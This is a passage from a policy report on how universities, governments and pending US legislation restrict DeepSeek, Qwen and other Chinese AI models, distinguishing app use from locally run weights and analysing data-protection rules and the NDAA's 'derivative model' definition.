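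- Texas State University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* describes exceptions for investigations, for winding down old accounts and for internet access in student housing, but not for research. Staff can still apply with a detailed business justification, and only the president can approve. The university also intends to review research projects and grants for prohibited technologies.
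- Stephen F. Austin State University's *Prohibited Technologies & Covered Applications (Texas DIR)* mentions research as a possible ground for an exception and gives the job of approving it to the information security office.
- UT Arlington, in an undated notice that may be out of date, told staff that it had asked the University of Texas System for exceptions for teaching and research and was waiting for an answer.

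A researcher who moves from one Texas university to another may have to apply again under different conditions, even though both follow the same state list.

### Virginia and New York

Virginia's ban covers only one developer, DeepSeek. On 11 February 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin issued Executive Order 46, which bans DeepSeek AI and the company's other applications from state devices and networks. Public universities then announced their own versions of the ban.

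George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) bars staff and contractors from opening or downloading DeepSeek AI, or any of the company's other applications, on university equipment. It also bars everyone from doing so over the university's networks, even on a personal device. People may still use DeepSeek for personal business on their own devices over other networks. This includes employees who receive a university stipend to use their own phones for work, which makes the rule much looser than the one in Texas. The only exception George Mason mentions is for law enforcement.

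William & Mary's *DeepSeek AI is no longer permitted on W&M’s network and devices* (2025) sets out similar rules, which took effect on 18 February. Anyone who had installed the DeepSeek application on a university device had to delete it, and university units had to tell contractors who had been issued such devices to do the same. The university mentions an exception for public safety but none for research.

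Neither university says whether its ban covers downloaded weights. Weights aren't an application in the ordinary sense, so a researcher could argue that the order doesn't cover R1's. But "DeepSeek AI" could mean the model itself, in which case George Mason's ban on downloading it over campus networks might apply to a copy from Hugging Face.

Virginia Tech describes the same executive order more narrowly, as requiring state bodies to stop using "DeepSeek's cloud-native website or applications". It tells researchers who want to work with downloaded language models to ask its Advanced Research Computing group for guidance. This suggests that the university doesn't read the order as banning downloaded weights, though the university doesn't expressly allow anyone to run R1. A researcher at George Mason or William & Mary could cite Virginia Tech's reading when asking her own university for a decision,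 but couldn't rely on it unless her university agreed.

New York's ban also names only DeepSeek. Under it, students and staff at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), may not download, access or use DeepSeek AI on university devices or networks (Zamer, 2026, *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban*). Governor Kathy Hochul justified the ban by citing foreign surveillance, censorship, data harvesting and the theft of technology secrets. Of these concerns, only censorship clearly remains when the model runs offline.

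Buffalo doesn't mention weights or a research exception, but it gives researchers an email address for questions about DeepSeek. It also requires all AI tools, "whether free or paid", to be approved by its software review team. A laboratory may therefore need approval to run Qwen, although the ban doesn't name Qwen's developer, Alibaba.

The State of Oklahoma's *Prohibited Technology* (2025) lists DeepSeek as "Generative AI", added on 3 March 2025, with the notes field blank. The entry doesn't show whether the state meant the app or the model.

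### Universities that address weights directly

The University of Idaho has one of the clearest bans on downloaded copies. On 7 August 2025, its chief information officer and its vice president for research told employees to stop using DeepSeek immediately and delete any downloaded copies (Ewart and Nomura, 2025, *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*). As their reason, they cited the Department of Energy's restrictions, which they said covered "downloadable 'open weights' AI models".

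Their order is broader than the restriction they describe. By their account, the department prohibits DeepSeek on its own devices, on equipment bought with its money and on equipment connected to its networks. But they told employees to delete their copies without limiting the order to that equipment, so a group running R1 on a privately funded server would apparently have to delete it too. A simple campus-wide rule is easier to enforce and avoids arguments over which machines are indirectly connected to the department's network.

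Idaho's earlier policy was more lenient. The Argonaut quotes its advice to limit use of DeepSeek outside research that the security office had approved. Ewart told the newspaper that several employees had used DeepSeek models before the ban. His main security concern, that the university would lose control of data people entered into the online service, doesn't apply to a local copy. But he also argued that the university had to follow the department's rules to remain eligible for its funding, which does apply to local copies. Researchers can still ask for exceptions, which the security office decides case by case.

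Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, bans DeepSeek from its shared computing cluster, even offline. Its cluster guidelines prohibit "any use of DeepSeek", including its models and tools built around them. The centre generally allows researchers to run and fine-tune other open-source models if the weights stay on internal storage and the model has no outbound network access. Qwen appears to qualify, unless the centre restricts it in other guidance. Both models would be equally isolated, so the risk of data reaching China can't explain the difference in treatment. The centre says it is following bans by other institutions and governments.

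A ban on one developer can disrupt an experiment that uses models from more than one. At Idaho or Fred Hutch, Haseeb and Tahir could have run their Qwen models but would have had to replace the DeepSeek model that graded the answers. At Texas A&M, the Qwen models would have been a problem too.

Two Canadian universities allow the weights that Idaho and Texas A&M forbid. Both acted after Canada's federal government had restricted DeepSeek on its own devices. The University of British Columbia reviewed public information and outside security assessments, and objected to the app's data collection and weak encryption. UBC found that the model, if downloaded from a reputable source, was "not currently known to be high risk", and listed it as an alternative to the app. But its rule on the app covers any personal device that logs in to a university system, including the library's.

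The University of Victoria took nearly the same position on 1 May 2025. It restricts the app on its network, its own devices and personal devices used for university business, but people who need the model for research may download it and run it locally (UVic, 2025).

Texas A&M and UBC both knew that DeepSeek's model was separate from its app. UBC judged the model's risk acceptable. At Texas A&M, McLarty had to work out what the state's list covered, and he chose the cautious reading because the state hadn't answered. So the universities' different rules are not evidence that security experts disagree about the danger of downloaded weights.

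Barry Robbins, chief information officer of Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T), told users to avoid DeepSeek's website, mobile app and API, but allowed them to run the model locally or through Amazon's cloud service if they used only public data. A researcher there could run published safety tests on R1, but couldn't use it to summarise a confidential interview transcript, even on an offline machine.

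Minton's notice at Washington University in St. Louis neither approves nor forbids local copies. She promised further guidance while the university continued to evaluate them, so a researcher should ask before starting a project that depends on one.

### The rules compared

In the table, "silent" means the university's published rule doesn't mention downloaded weights. The rule may still cover them, particularly in Texas, where the state's list overrides a university's summary of it. A university might also grant a research exception on request, even where none appears.

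| Institution | Date | Who ordered it | Developers covered | App or weights | Personal devices | Research exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M University System | February 2025, regulation revised June 2026 | Texas | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and others on the state list | App and weights for DeepSeek, silent on other developers' weights | Banned if used for state business | Yes, if the university's head approves |
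| University of Houston System | December 2024, follows later changes to the state list | Texas | State list | Silent | Banned if used for university business | Yes, on a dedicated device, if the chancellor or president approves |
| UT Austin | Blocked from 27 February 2025 | Texas | State list | Names DeepSeek's app, silent on weights | Banned if used for university business, including research | None mentioned |
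| George Mason University | 21 February 2025 | Virginia | DeepSeek | Silent | Banned on university networks | None mentioned |
| William & Mary | 18 February 2025 | Virginia | DeepSeek | Silent | Banned on the university network | None mentioned |
| Virginia Tech | Undated | Virginia | DeepSeek | Website and apps, with separate guidance for downloaded models | Students may use DeepSeek on their own devices off the university's networks | None mentioned |
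| University at Buffalo | Notice of 7 January 2026 | New York and SUNY | DeepSeek | Silent | Banned on university networks | None mentioned, but researchers can email questions |
| University of Idaho | 7 August 2025 | The university, citing the Department of Energy | DeepSeek | App and weights | Website and API blocked on university networks | Case by case |
| Fred Hutch | Undated | The centre | DeepSeek | App and weights on its research cluster | Not mentioned | None mentioned for DeepSeek |
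| UBC | Updated 21 March 2025 | The university | DeepSeek | App only, weights allowed | App banned if the device is used for university business or logs in to university systems | Not needed for weights |
| UVic | 1 May 2025 | The university | DeepSeek | App only, weights allowed for research | App restricted if used for university business | Local use allowed for research |
| Missouri S&T | Undated | The university | DeepSeek | Website, app and API, weights allowed with public data | Not mentioned | Not needed for local use with public data |
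| Washington University in St. Louis | Undated | The university | DeepSeek | Public version unsafe for non-public information, no decision on weights | Not mentioned | None mentioned |

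## What do data-security rules and bans outside the United States cover?

Data-security rules depend on what information a researcher holds and who else will be able to read it, whereas most of the American rules described so far depend on who made a product. These rules can stop a researcher from sending interview transcripts to DeepSeek's servers without affecting the copy of R1 on her laboratory's computer. Many foreign governments have also banned DeepSeek from official devices, and a few expressly exempt models that run locally.

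### The US rule on bulk personal data

The main American data-security rule is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which came out 12 days before DeepSeek released R1. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give China and certain other countries, or companies based there, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. According to ARE Law's *Bulk Data Rule Effective October 6, 2025*, the rule took effect on 8 April 2025, with a grace period until 8 July and some further duties from October.

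The rule covers six categories of data: genetic and similar biological data, biometric identifiers, precise locations, health data, financial data, and certain combinations of personal identifiers. Each category has a threshold, such as more than 100 Americans for human genomic data and more than 10,000 for health data. The rule also counts anonymised and encrypted data, so removing patients' names doesn't exempt a dataset.

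The count includes everything that one American organisation shares with the same foreign organisation over 12 months. If six teams at a university each sent DeepSeek the health records of 2,000 patients, the university could exceed the threshold even though no single team did.

A large enough dataset falls under the rule only if the foreign party gains access through data brokerage or through a vendor, employment or investment agreement, as the University of Utah's *DOJ Bulk Access Data Rule* explains. A paid account with DeepSeek's API would be a vendor agreement with a Chinese company. The rule permits vendor agreements that meet federal security requirements, but those requirements are meant to keep the foreign company from seeing usable data, and DeepSeek's model needs readable transcripts to label them. For bulk genomic data, the rule prohibits vendor agreements even if they meet the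 security requirements.

DeepSeek's free app is harder to classify, because a vendor agreement involves payment or "other consideration". A lawyer could argue that users' text counts as consideration, since DeepSeek may use it for training. A university would be unwise to rely on the argument that it doesn't.

None of this affects offline use, since no foreign company gains access to the data. Downloading the weights isn't a problem either, because the rule doesn't apply when a foreign company gives an American access to such data, as the University of Utah notes. Even if R1's weights contained traces of Americans' personal information, downloading them would bring that information into the United States.

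Federally funded research has a broad exemption. The rule, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, exempts transactions "conducted pursuant to a grant, contract, or other agreement" with the US government. It gives the example of a hospital with a federal grant to study human genomes. The rule has no general exemption for privately funded research, so a professor with a federal grant might lawfully share data that a colleague with foundation money could not.

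The exemption may still not cover a researcher who uses DeepSeek only because it is cheap. She would have to show that she sent the data under the grant, and a grant for studying chronic pain may not mention Chinese AI services. UC Merced's *DOJ Bulk Data Rule* describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering research "explicitly authorized by U.S. government agreements", and warns that its scope depends on federal interpretation. The University of California's *Compliance Alert 33* applies the rule to research, vendor and data-sharing agreements, so a laboratory can't assume that the rule doesn't cover its software accounts.

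### European privacy law

European privacy law has no minimum number of people. A single identifiable interview is enough for the GDPR to apply.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against DeepSeek. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek claimed it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and wasn't subject to the GDPR. But the website still worked in Italy, and people who had already registered could still use the service. The Garante therefore decided that the GDPR applied and found several breaches:

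- DeepSeek had not answered the authority's main questions.
- Its privacy policy was available only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of personal data.
- It stored users' data in China, in breach of the GDPR's security safeguards.
- It had not appointed a representative in the European Union.

The Garante ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service". It describes that service as an app, a website, software and related services, all run by the companies. A researcher in Milan who runs R1 on her own server processes the data herself, so the order doesn't apply to her.

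The order also doesn't decide whether DeepSeek lawfully used personal data to train its models, or whether it collected such data from the web, which the Garante had asked about two days earlier. A later ruling on training could matter more to people who use the weights than the ban on the service does. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later.

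Berlin's data protection commissioner focused on DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China. The EU has never formally found that China protects personal data adequately, and the commissioner concluded that DeepSeek had not shown convincingly that the data had equivalent protection there. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop the transfers or comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek didn't comply, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

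The notices weren't binding, and neither Apple nor Google removed the app. Removing it would not have taken down the website or the weights on Hugging Face. Christakis and Raj worry that such notices make the two companies the judges of complicated privacy disputes.

Christakis's earlier objection to the transfer argument, that users give their data to DeepSeek directly, doesn't help a research team much. A university in Berlin that pastes its participants' interviews into DeepSeek's website is sending other people's data to a company in China. That looks like an ordinary international transfer, and the university would be responsible for it. The chairman of the Dutch data protection authority similarly warned users that other people's data might end up in China without their knowledge.

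Running the model locally avoids the transfer, but the university must still have a legal basis for using the interviews and must keep them secure. Luxembourg's authority was more cautious about local copies, and in February 2025 it advised people to avoid installing DeepSeek's model or configuration files in their IT systems. This recommendation didn't make local use illegal.

### The Czech warning

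The Czech Republic's national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued one of the clearest official statements on local models in July 2025, in a formal warning about DeepSeek. *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) rates the threat as high and covers the company's products, apps, websites and web services, including its API, on devices that access certain important computer systems.

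One of the warning's two exemptions is for "security testing, research and analysis of the Affected Products". This wording covers research on DeepSeek's products, but not all research that uses them. A safety team could send jailbreaks to DeepSeek's API and count the refusals, but a medical team that used the same API to label interviews would struggle to argue that it was studying DeepSeek.

The other exemption is for DeepSeek's open-source language models, on three conditions:

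1. The entire source code is public and open to analysis.
2. The model runs locally.
3. The model cannot communicate with servers used by DeepSeek or its affiliates.

R1 doesn't clearly meet the first condition, because DeepSeek published the weights and the code for running them, but weights aren't source code in the usual sense. On a strict reading, the exemption might not cover any DeepSeek model. NÚKIB is unlikely to have intended that, since it wrote the exemption specifically for DeepSeek's models.

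A promise not to use DeepSeek's servers is not enough to meet the third condition. Masaryk University's *Warning* (2025) tells staff and students that a local model can still send web requests and leak data unless someone blocks its outside connections, for example with network rules. A machine with no network connection clearly meets the condition.

The exemption fits most of NÚKIB's reasons, which concern data collection, weak security in the mobile app and the Chinese state's power over DeepSeek. The agency also objects to censorship, which a downloaded model can retain, but does not present this as part of its main justification.

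Under NÚKIB's guidance on the warning, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), operators of the important systems must include the threat in their risk analysis and respond with suitable security measures. The warning is not itself a ban, and organisations outside the Cyber Security Act have no duty under it. A separate government resolution bans selected DeepSeek products on state-owned devices and overrides the warning for the public authorities it covers. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) describes the resolution as a ban on the company's services in public administration.

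The warning binds at least some Czech universities. UJEP (2025), a public university in Ústí nad Labem, told its staff that the law obliged it to assess the threat and introduce security measures. Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025) bans DeepSeek's services for business purposes on work devices and on personal devices connected to the university's network. It repeats both of NÚKIB's exemptions, so the university's researchers may run R1 offline. Masaryk University advises against DeepSeek's products even for personal use and recommends Microsoft Copilot instead.

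In September 2025 NÚKIB issued another warning, about sending system and user data to China. NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 3. 9. 2025* (2025) describes the threat in terms of where the data goes and doesn't limit it to one developer. A service running Qwen on servers in China would raise the same concern as DeepSeek's, but an offline copy of Qwen would send no data there.

### Australia

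Australia issued Direction 001-2025 on 4 February 2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's security rules. It requires government bodies to stop anyone from opening, using or installing DeepSeek's products, apps or web services on their systems and devices, and to remove any they find, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

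The direction binds only non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are federal bodies that are legally part of the government itself, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* notes that it doesn't cover private citizens or corporate government entities such as Australia Post. It doesn't cover universities either, because they are separate corporations. It does cover government scientists at the Bureau of Meteorology. Agencies can seek exemptions only for national security or regulatory work, not for research.

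It is less clear whether "products" includes downloaded weights. Capital Brief's *Australia’s DeepSeek ban ‘challenging to enforce’ due to open source code* points out that models anyone can download, modify and deploy are hard to regulate. Some state governments addressed this problem in their own versions of the ban.

The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* excludes an open-source model from its definition of DeepSeek products if "the entire codebase is available for inspection", the model runs locally on a government system and suitable safeguards are in place. The codebase condition creates the same difficulty for R1 as the Czech wording. The South Australian Government has a similar exemption.

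Neither the federal direction nor the state versions ban Chinese models in general. WA Government (2025) states that Western Australia's position "does not extend to the use of other AI products", so it does not restrict Qwen. Before giving staff access to most providers of hosted AI services, however, federal agencies must assess the risk of foreign ownership, control or influence. The Department of Home Affairs exempts OpenAI, Anthropic and certain certified hosts from this assessment, but Alibaba's hosted Qwen service would presumably need one.

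### Taiwan, South Korea and Canada

Taiwan barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek's products on 31 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* cites concerns about data crossing the border and information leaking to China. Its summary doesn't mention model weights or universities. A public university might count as a government entity, so its researchers should ask whether the order applies to them before installing R1.

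The same order restricts the use of any generative AI to process confidential, personal or undisclosed information. For a government hospital processing patient interviews, this could be a bigger obstacle than the DeepSeek ban, because the restriction applies regardless of who developed the model and might also cover offline models.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts and information about their devices and apps to a ByteDance company without their consent. At the regulator's request, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, though existing users kept access. The regulator later told DeepSeek to delete the transferred data, improve its security and publish a full privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek accepted and brought the app back on 28 April. During the inspection, it also let users opt out of having their prompts used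 for training.

Several South Korean ministries, including those for defence and foreign affairs, separately blocked DeepSeek on their own networks. Christakis and Raj describe no similar order to universities. Neither the ministries' blocks nor the regulator's action targeted downloaded weights.

On 7 February 2025 the Canadian government's chief information officer recommended that departments restrict the DeepSeek chatbot because of privacy concerns. Shared Services Canada, which runs computer systems for 43 departments, then restricted the chatbot on all the mobile devices it manages. The federal measure doesn't bind universities, and the two Canadian universities that wrote similar rules allow local copies.

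Governments can also object to a chatbot but accept the model behind it. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices, but the IT minister said DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks.

| Government | Products and apps | Web services | Downloaded weights | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (federal) | Yes | Yes | Unclear, though Victoria and South Australia exempt local models | Not bound |
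| Czech Republic (NÚKIB's warning) | Yes | Yes, including the API | Exempt if run locally with no link to DeepSeek's servers | Bound if they run systems covered by the Cyber Security Act |
| Taiwan | Yes | Probably, as DeepSeek products | Not mentioned | Unclear for public universities |
| South Korea | App suspended, then restored | Blocked by several ministries | Not mentioned | No order to universities |
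| Canada (federal) | Chatbot restricted | Chatbot restricted | Not mentioned | Not bound |

### Labelling patient interviews

Suppose a team at an American university has interviewed 60 patients about living with chronic pain. The team wants to use a DeepSeek model to label each interview passage by topic, such as sleep, work or medication.

The team could send the transcripts to DeepSeek's API. Sixty patients are far below the Justice Department's threshold of 10,000 for health data, so the rule probably wouldn't forbid this unless the university had already sent DeepSeek much more. The rule would apply to a national study with 12,000 patients. The small team still has other duties. The patients may have agreed to let only the researchers read their interviews, and the university's ethics board would probably object to a service that keeps the text in China and may train on it. If the interviews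 came from a hospital, US health-privacy law might also require a contract governing how an outside company handles them.

A European team would have a legal problem with the first transcript. A team at Charles University would also break its university's ban, because the exemption for research on DeepSeek doesn't cover labelling interviews.

The second option is to use an American host. Stoyanovich testified to a House committee that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were available on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. With a host like this, DeepSeek never gains access to the interviews, so the Justice Department's rule would normally not apply even to the study of 12,000 patients. The team would still need terms from the host suitable for medical data. A European team would also have to justify sending the interviews to the United States, or choose servers in Europe.

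The Czech warning leaves unclear whether it covers a copy of R1 run by an American host. The host, not DeepSeek, provides the service, which suggests that the warning doesn't apply. But NÚKIB exempts DeepSeek's models only when they run locally, and a Czech hospital that uses a server in Virginia isn't running the model locally. Victoria's rule looks stricter, because it covers products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly" and requires an exempt model to run on a government system.

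The third option is to download the weights and run them on an offline server at the university. No one outside the university then receives the interviews, whether there are 60 or 12,000. If the team has no computing cluster for the full R1, a smaller distilled version might be good enough for sorting passages by topic. The team could check this by labelling a few interviews by hand and comparing those labels with the model's.

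Offline use also leaves the university with all the responsibility for protecting the data. Taboga observes that healthcare providers often need a supplier they can hold contractually liable, and that downloaded weights don't come with one. If a staff member copied the transcripts from the server, the university couldn't blame a host. It would have to control who can log in, keep the disks secure and make sure nobody reconnects the machine.

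| | DeepSeek's API | American host | Offline server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the interviews | DeepSeek, in China | The host | Nobody outside the university |
| US Justice Department rule | Could forbid it above the threshold | Normally doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| GDPR, for a European team | Transfer to China, hard to justify | Possible transfer to the United States | No transfer, but other duties remain |
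| Czech warning | Covered | Unclear | Exempt if the model can't contact DeepSeek's servers |

The offline server is the safest choice under the data rules, but a ban on the developer would still apply. At Texas A&M, the team would need the university president's approval to run DeepSeek's weights, even though no patient's words would leave the building.

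## What would the bills before Congress add?

Four bills would tighten the federal rules on Chinese AI. All four concern what federal agencies and their contractors buy and use, so none would stop a university from downloading Qwen for a project without federal money. The biggest change for researchers would come from section 1651 of the Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027, which would extend the Defense Department's ban on DeepSeek to ten more developers, including Alibaba, and to models derived from theirs.

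None of the four appears to have become law by early December 2026. Three are stand-alone bills with little time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it has to start from the beginning. The fourth, Section 1651, has a better chance because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

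Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, proposed in January 2025, goes beyond government use to cover imports, which raises different legal questions.

### DeepSeek on government devices

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is the narrowest of the four bills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced it in February 2025, less than three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. They modelled it on the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would write standards requiring agencies to remove DeepSeek's application and any successor to it from their equipment.

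The executive branch has since done most of this without Congress. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Separate bans already covered the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The act would mainly make the civilian ban harder to undo, since a later administration could withdraw the DHS order but would need Congress to repeal a law.

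The act might also affect some universities. After the TikTok law passed, the government wrote a procurement rule that bans the app on any equipment a contractor uses for a federal contract, including employees' own phones. A similar rule for DeepSeek would apply to a professor working under a NASA contract but not to one with a NASA grant, because procurement rules don't govern grants. Even under a contract, a ban on the app probably wouldn't cover R1's weights on an offline server.

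### A public list of foreign models

The No Adversarial AI Act is wider because it covers more than one company. MeriTalk reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, introduced the bill during a hearing in June 2025. EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies* describes a matching Senate bill and a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

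The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that assesses the security of products the government buys, would decide which models to ban, publish a list of them, and update it every 180 days. Agencies could not buy or use a listed model without an exemption. According to PYMNTS, a developer could get its product removed from the list by providing credible evidence that foreign adversaries neither control nor influence the product. Alibaba would find that hard to show because it is based in China.

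With a list, a federal scientist could look up a model instead of working out whether its developer is "supported by" High-Flyer. But with up to 180 days between updates, a list published on 1 July 2026 could have left out Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, until late December. The council could avoid this delay by listing developers instead of individual models.

Derivative models would be harder to list, because anyone can publish another under a new name. If the council listed only the originals, an agency might argue that a renamed fine-tune was allowed.

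The list could also affect people the act doesn't bind. Fred Hutch banned DeepSeek from its cluster partly because other institutions had done so, and a public federal list would give cautious universities more names to add to their own bans. Another bill, which advanced in September 2026, would publicise the risks of Chinese models and promote American open-source ones, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star. That publicity might have a similar effect on universities without forbidding anything.

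Moolenaar's bill evidently hadn't passed by 20 November 2026, when he and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee were still recommending that the government bar Chinese models from its systems.

### Software built on Chinese models

The China FIREWALL Act would extend the ban to American software companies, because agencies could not acquire software that relies on a banned model. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Gottheimer introduced the bill on 1 October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. It would forbid agencies to use or buy AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove such models from existing systems. OMB would have 60 days after enactment to issue the rules.

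Suppose a start-up sells a tool for testing whether AI systems behave safely, and the tool uses Qwen to grade their answers. As Zhou describes the bill, a federal laboratory could not buy the tool, even if the start-up ran Qwen on its own computers in the United States. A university could still buy it with a grant. But the start-up might replace Qwen for all its customers rather than maintain two versions, and a research group using the tool would then have to switch graders halfway through a project.

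More generally, Zhou expects companies that serve agencies or defence contractors to rely less on Chinese models as a side effect. If cloud providers reacted that way, researchers could lose the American-hosted copies of R1. The bill wouldn't require them to drop R1, since a cloud service that offers it among many other models doesn't rely on it.

Much would depend on what "relies on" means. The phrase clearly covers a program that sends each question to Qwen, but probably not one whose developers used Qwen once, two years ago, to write test cases.

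### What section 1651 would change

Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on 15 June, would amend section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Section 1532 bans DeepSeek from Defense Department systems and contract work but does not restrict most other Chinese models unless the Secretary of Defense issues guidance.

| Developer | Section 1532 now | After section 1651 |
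|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Banned | Banned, along with derivatives |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and 01.AI | Banned only if the Secretary issues guidance | Banned, along with derivatives |
| Other Chinese developers, such as StepFun | Banned only if the Secretary issues guidance | The Secretary must issue guidance on AI that he determines is a national security risk |

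Zhou's summary of the section is broadly right but differs from the bill in three important ways. It omits ByteDance, so a reader might think the ban wouldn't cover ByteDance's Seed-OSS, one of the models in Tagade and colleagues' experiments. It also says that the Secretary's guidance would prohibit the named developers' models, but the bill includes those models, along with DeepSeek's, in its definition of covered artificial intelligence, so the ban on them doesn't depend on guidance. Finally, the summary differs from the bill on derivative models.

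Guidance would still matter for developers the bill doesn't name. Section 1532 requires the Secretary only to "consider issuing" guidance, and section 1651 would replace those words with "issue". The Secretary would keep some discretion, because the guidance would still cover only AI that he determines to be a risk. If he found that StepFun's models posed no risk, contractors could keep using them.

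Contractors would have 90 days to stop using a model after the Secretary issued guidance on it, but apparently no time to stop using models from the ten named developers. Section 1532 gave contractors 30 days from its enactment, a period that ended in January 2026, and section 1651 doesn't set a new date. Read literally, the bill would put a university using Qwen under a defence contract in breach on the day the President signed it. The drafters may have overlooked this. The draft has other flaws, such as calling one developer "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", which looks like a phrase copied from a news story.

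House and Senate negotiators could still rewrite section 1651 or drop it, because Congress was still deciding in early December what the final bill would contain. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' drafts in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still the Armed Services Committee's draft.

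### What counts as a derivative

Under section 1651, a *derivative model* is an AI model whose "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come "in whole or in material part" from another AI model. The definition covers fine-tuning, distillation, merging, quantization (a common way of compressing a model) and "any other adaptation technique".

The phrase "substantially derived" is Zhou's paraphrase and doesn't appear in the section. The Senate's wording may cover more models than the paraphrase suggests, which could matter in a dispute. "Substantial" usually means large, while lawyers generally call something material if it is important enough to affect a decision, even if it is small.

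Section 1651 doesn't specify how much is material or who decides. Section 1650, just before it in the bill, handles a similar problem more carefully. It would make AI suppliers label answers that draw on foreign propaganda, and would require a Pentagon official to set "thresholds for materiality", including for answers that come only partly from such a source. Congress could easily add the same instruction to section 1651. Without it, contractors would have to guess how much is material until the department or a court decided.

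"Training outputs" is also unclear. It could mean text that one model writes and another learns from, which would fit the reference to distillation. It could also mean whatever a training process produces, which "weights" and "parameters" would already largely cover.

There is good reason to cover derivatives in some way, because if the ban applied only to models that Alibaba itself had released, a supplier could briefly fine-tune Qwen, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon. But the methods on the list preserve very different amounts of the original model. Compression keeps nearly all of it, while distillation may pass on only a style of reasoning to a model that another company built from scratch.

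### Four models under the definition

**DeepSeek's distilled Llama** is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. Section 1651 would ban it both because DeepSeek developed it and because it is a derivative of R1 by distillation, even though Meta did most of the original training. DeepSeek's role as developer probably brings it under the existing law too. Llama itself would stay legal, because the definition covers models made from a Chinese model but not the other models used to make them.

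Section 1651 would clearly cover Haseeb and Tahir's medical model, a safety team's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The section names both Alibaba and fine-tuning, and nearly everything in the model's weights comes from Alibaba's training. The team therefore could not use the model on a defence contract without a waiver. The definition applies regardless of purpose, so a model that researchers have deliberately made worse and would never deploy counts just as much as a commercial product.

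Researchers often save a fine-tune as an *adapter*, a small file that holds only the changes to the original weights. Even if an adapter counted as a model in its own right, that wouldn't help the team much, because nobody can use it without also loading Qwen.

**An American model trained partly on Qwen's outputs.** The answer depends on what counts as a "material part". Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of worked solutions, half of which Qwen generated. Qwen's text makes up about 0.005% of all the training data, a trivial share by volume. But it makes up half of the fine-tuning data, which taught the model how to answer questions, so its effect on the model's behaviour might be very large.

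The definition doesn't specify which of these measures to use. A third would be to retrain the model without Qwen's solutions and measure how much worse it performs, but few laboratories would pay for that solely to satisfy a contracting officer.

The question is harder still if the laboratory used Qwen only to pick the best solutions from a set that people wrote, because Qwen would then have influenced the model without contributing any text to its training data. It is also harder if the laboratory collected Qwen's writing by accident, since the web now contains a great deal of AI-generated text. Presumably the word "material" would exclude accidental traces, since otherwise the ban could cover almost every new model.

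A *probe* is a small program trained to read one piece of information from a larger model's internal activity. For example, a researcher might run Qwen on thousands of true and false statements, record the numbers it computes at one layer, and train a probe to predict from those numbers whether a statement is true. Qwen2.5-32B represents each token with 5,120 numbers at each layer, so a simple probe needs only about 5,120 weights, compared with Qwen's 32 billion.

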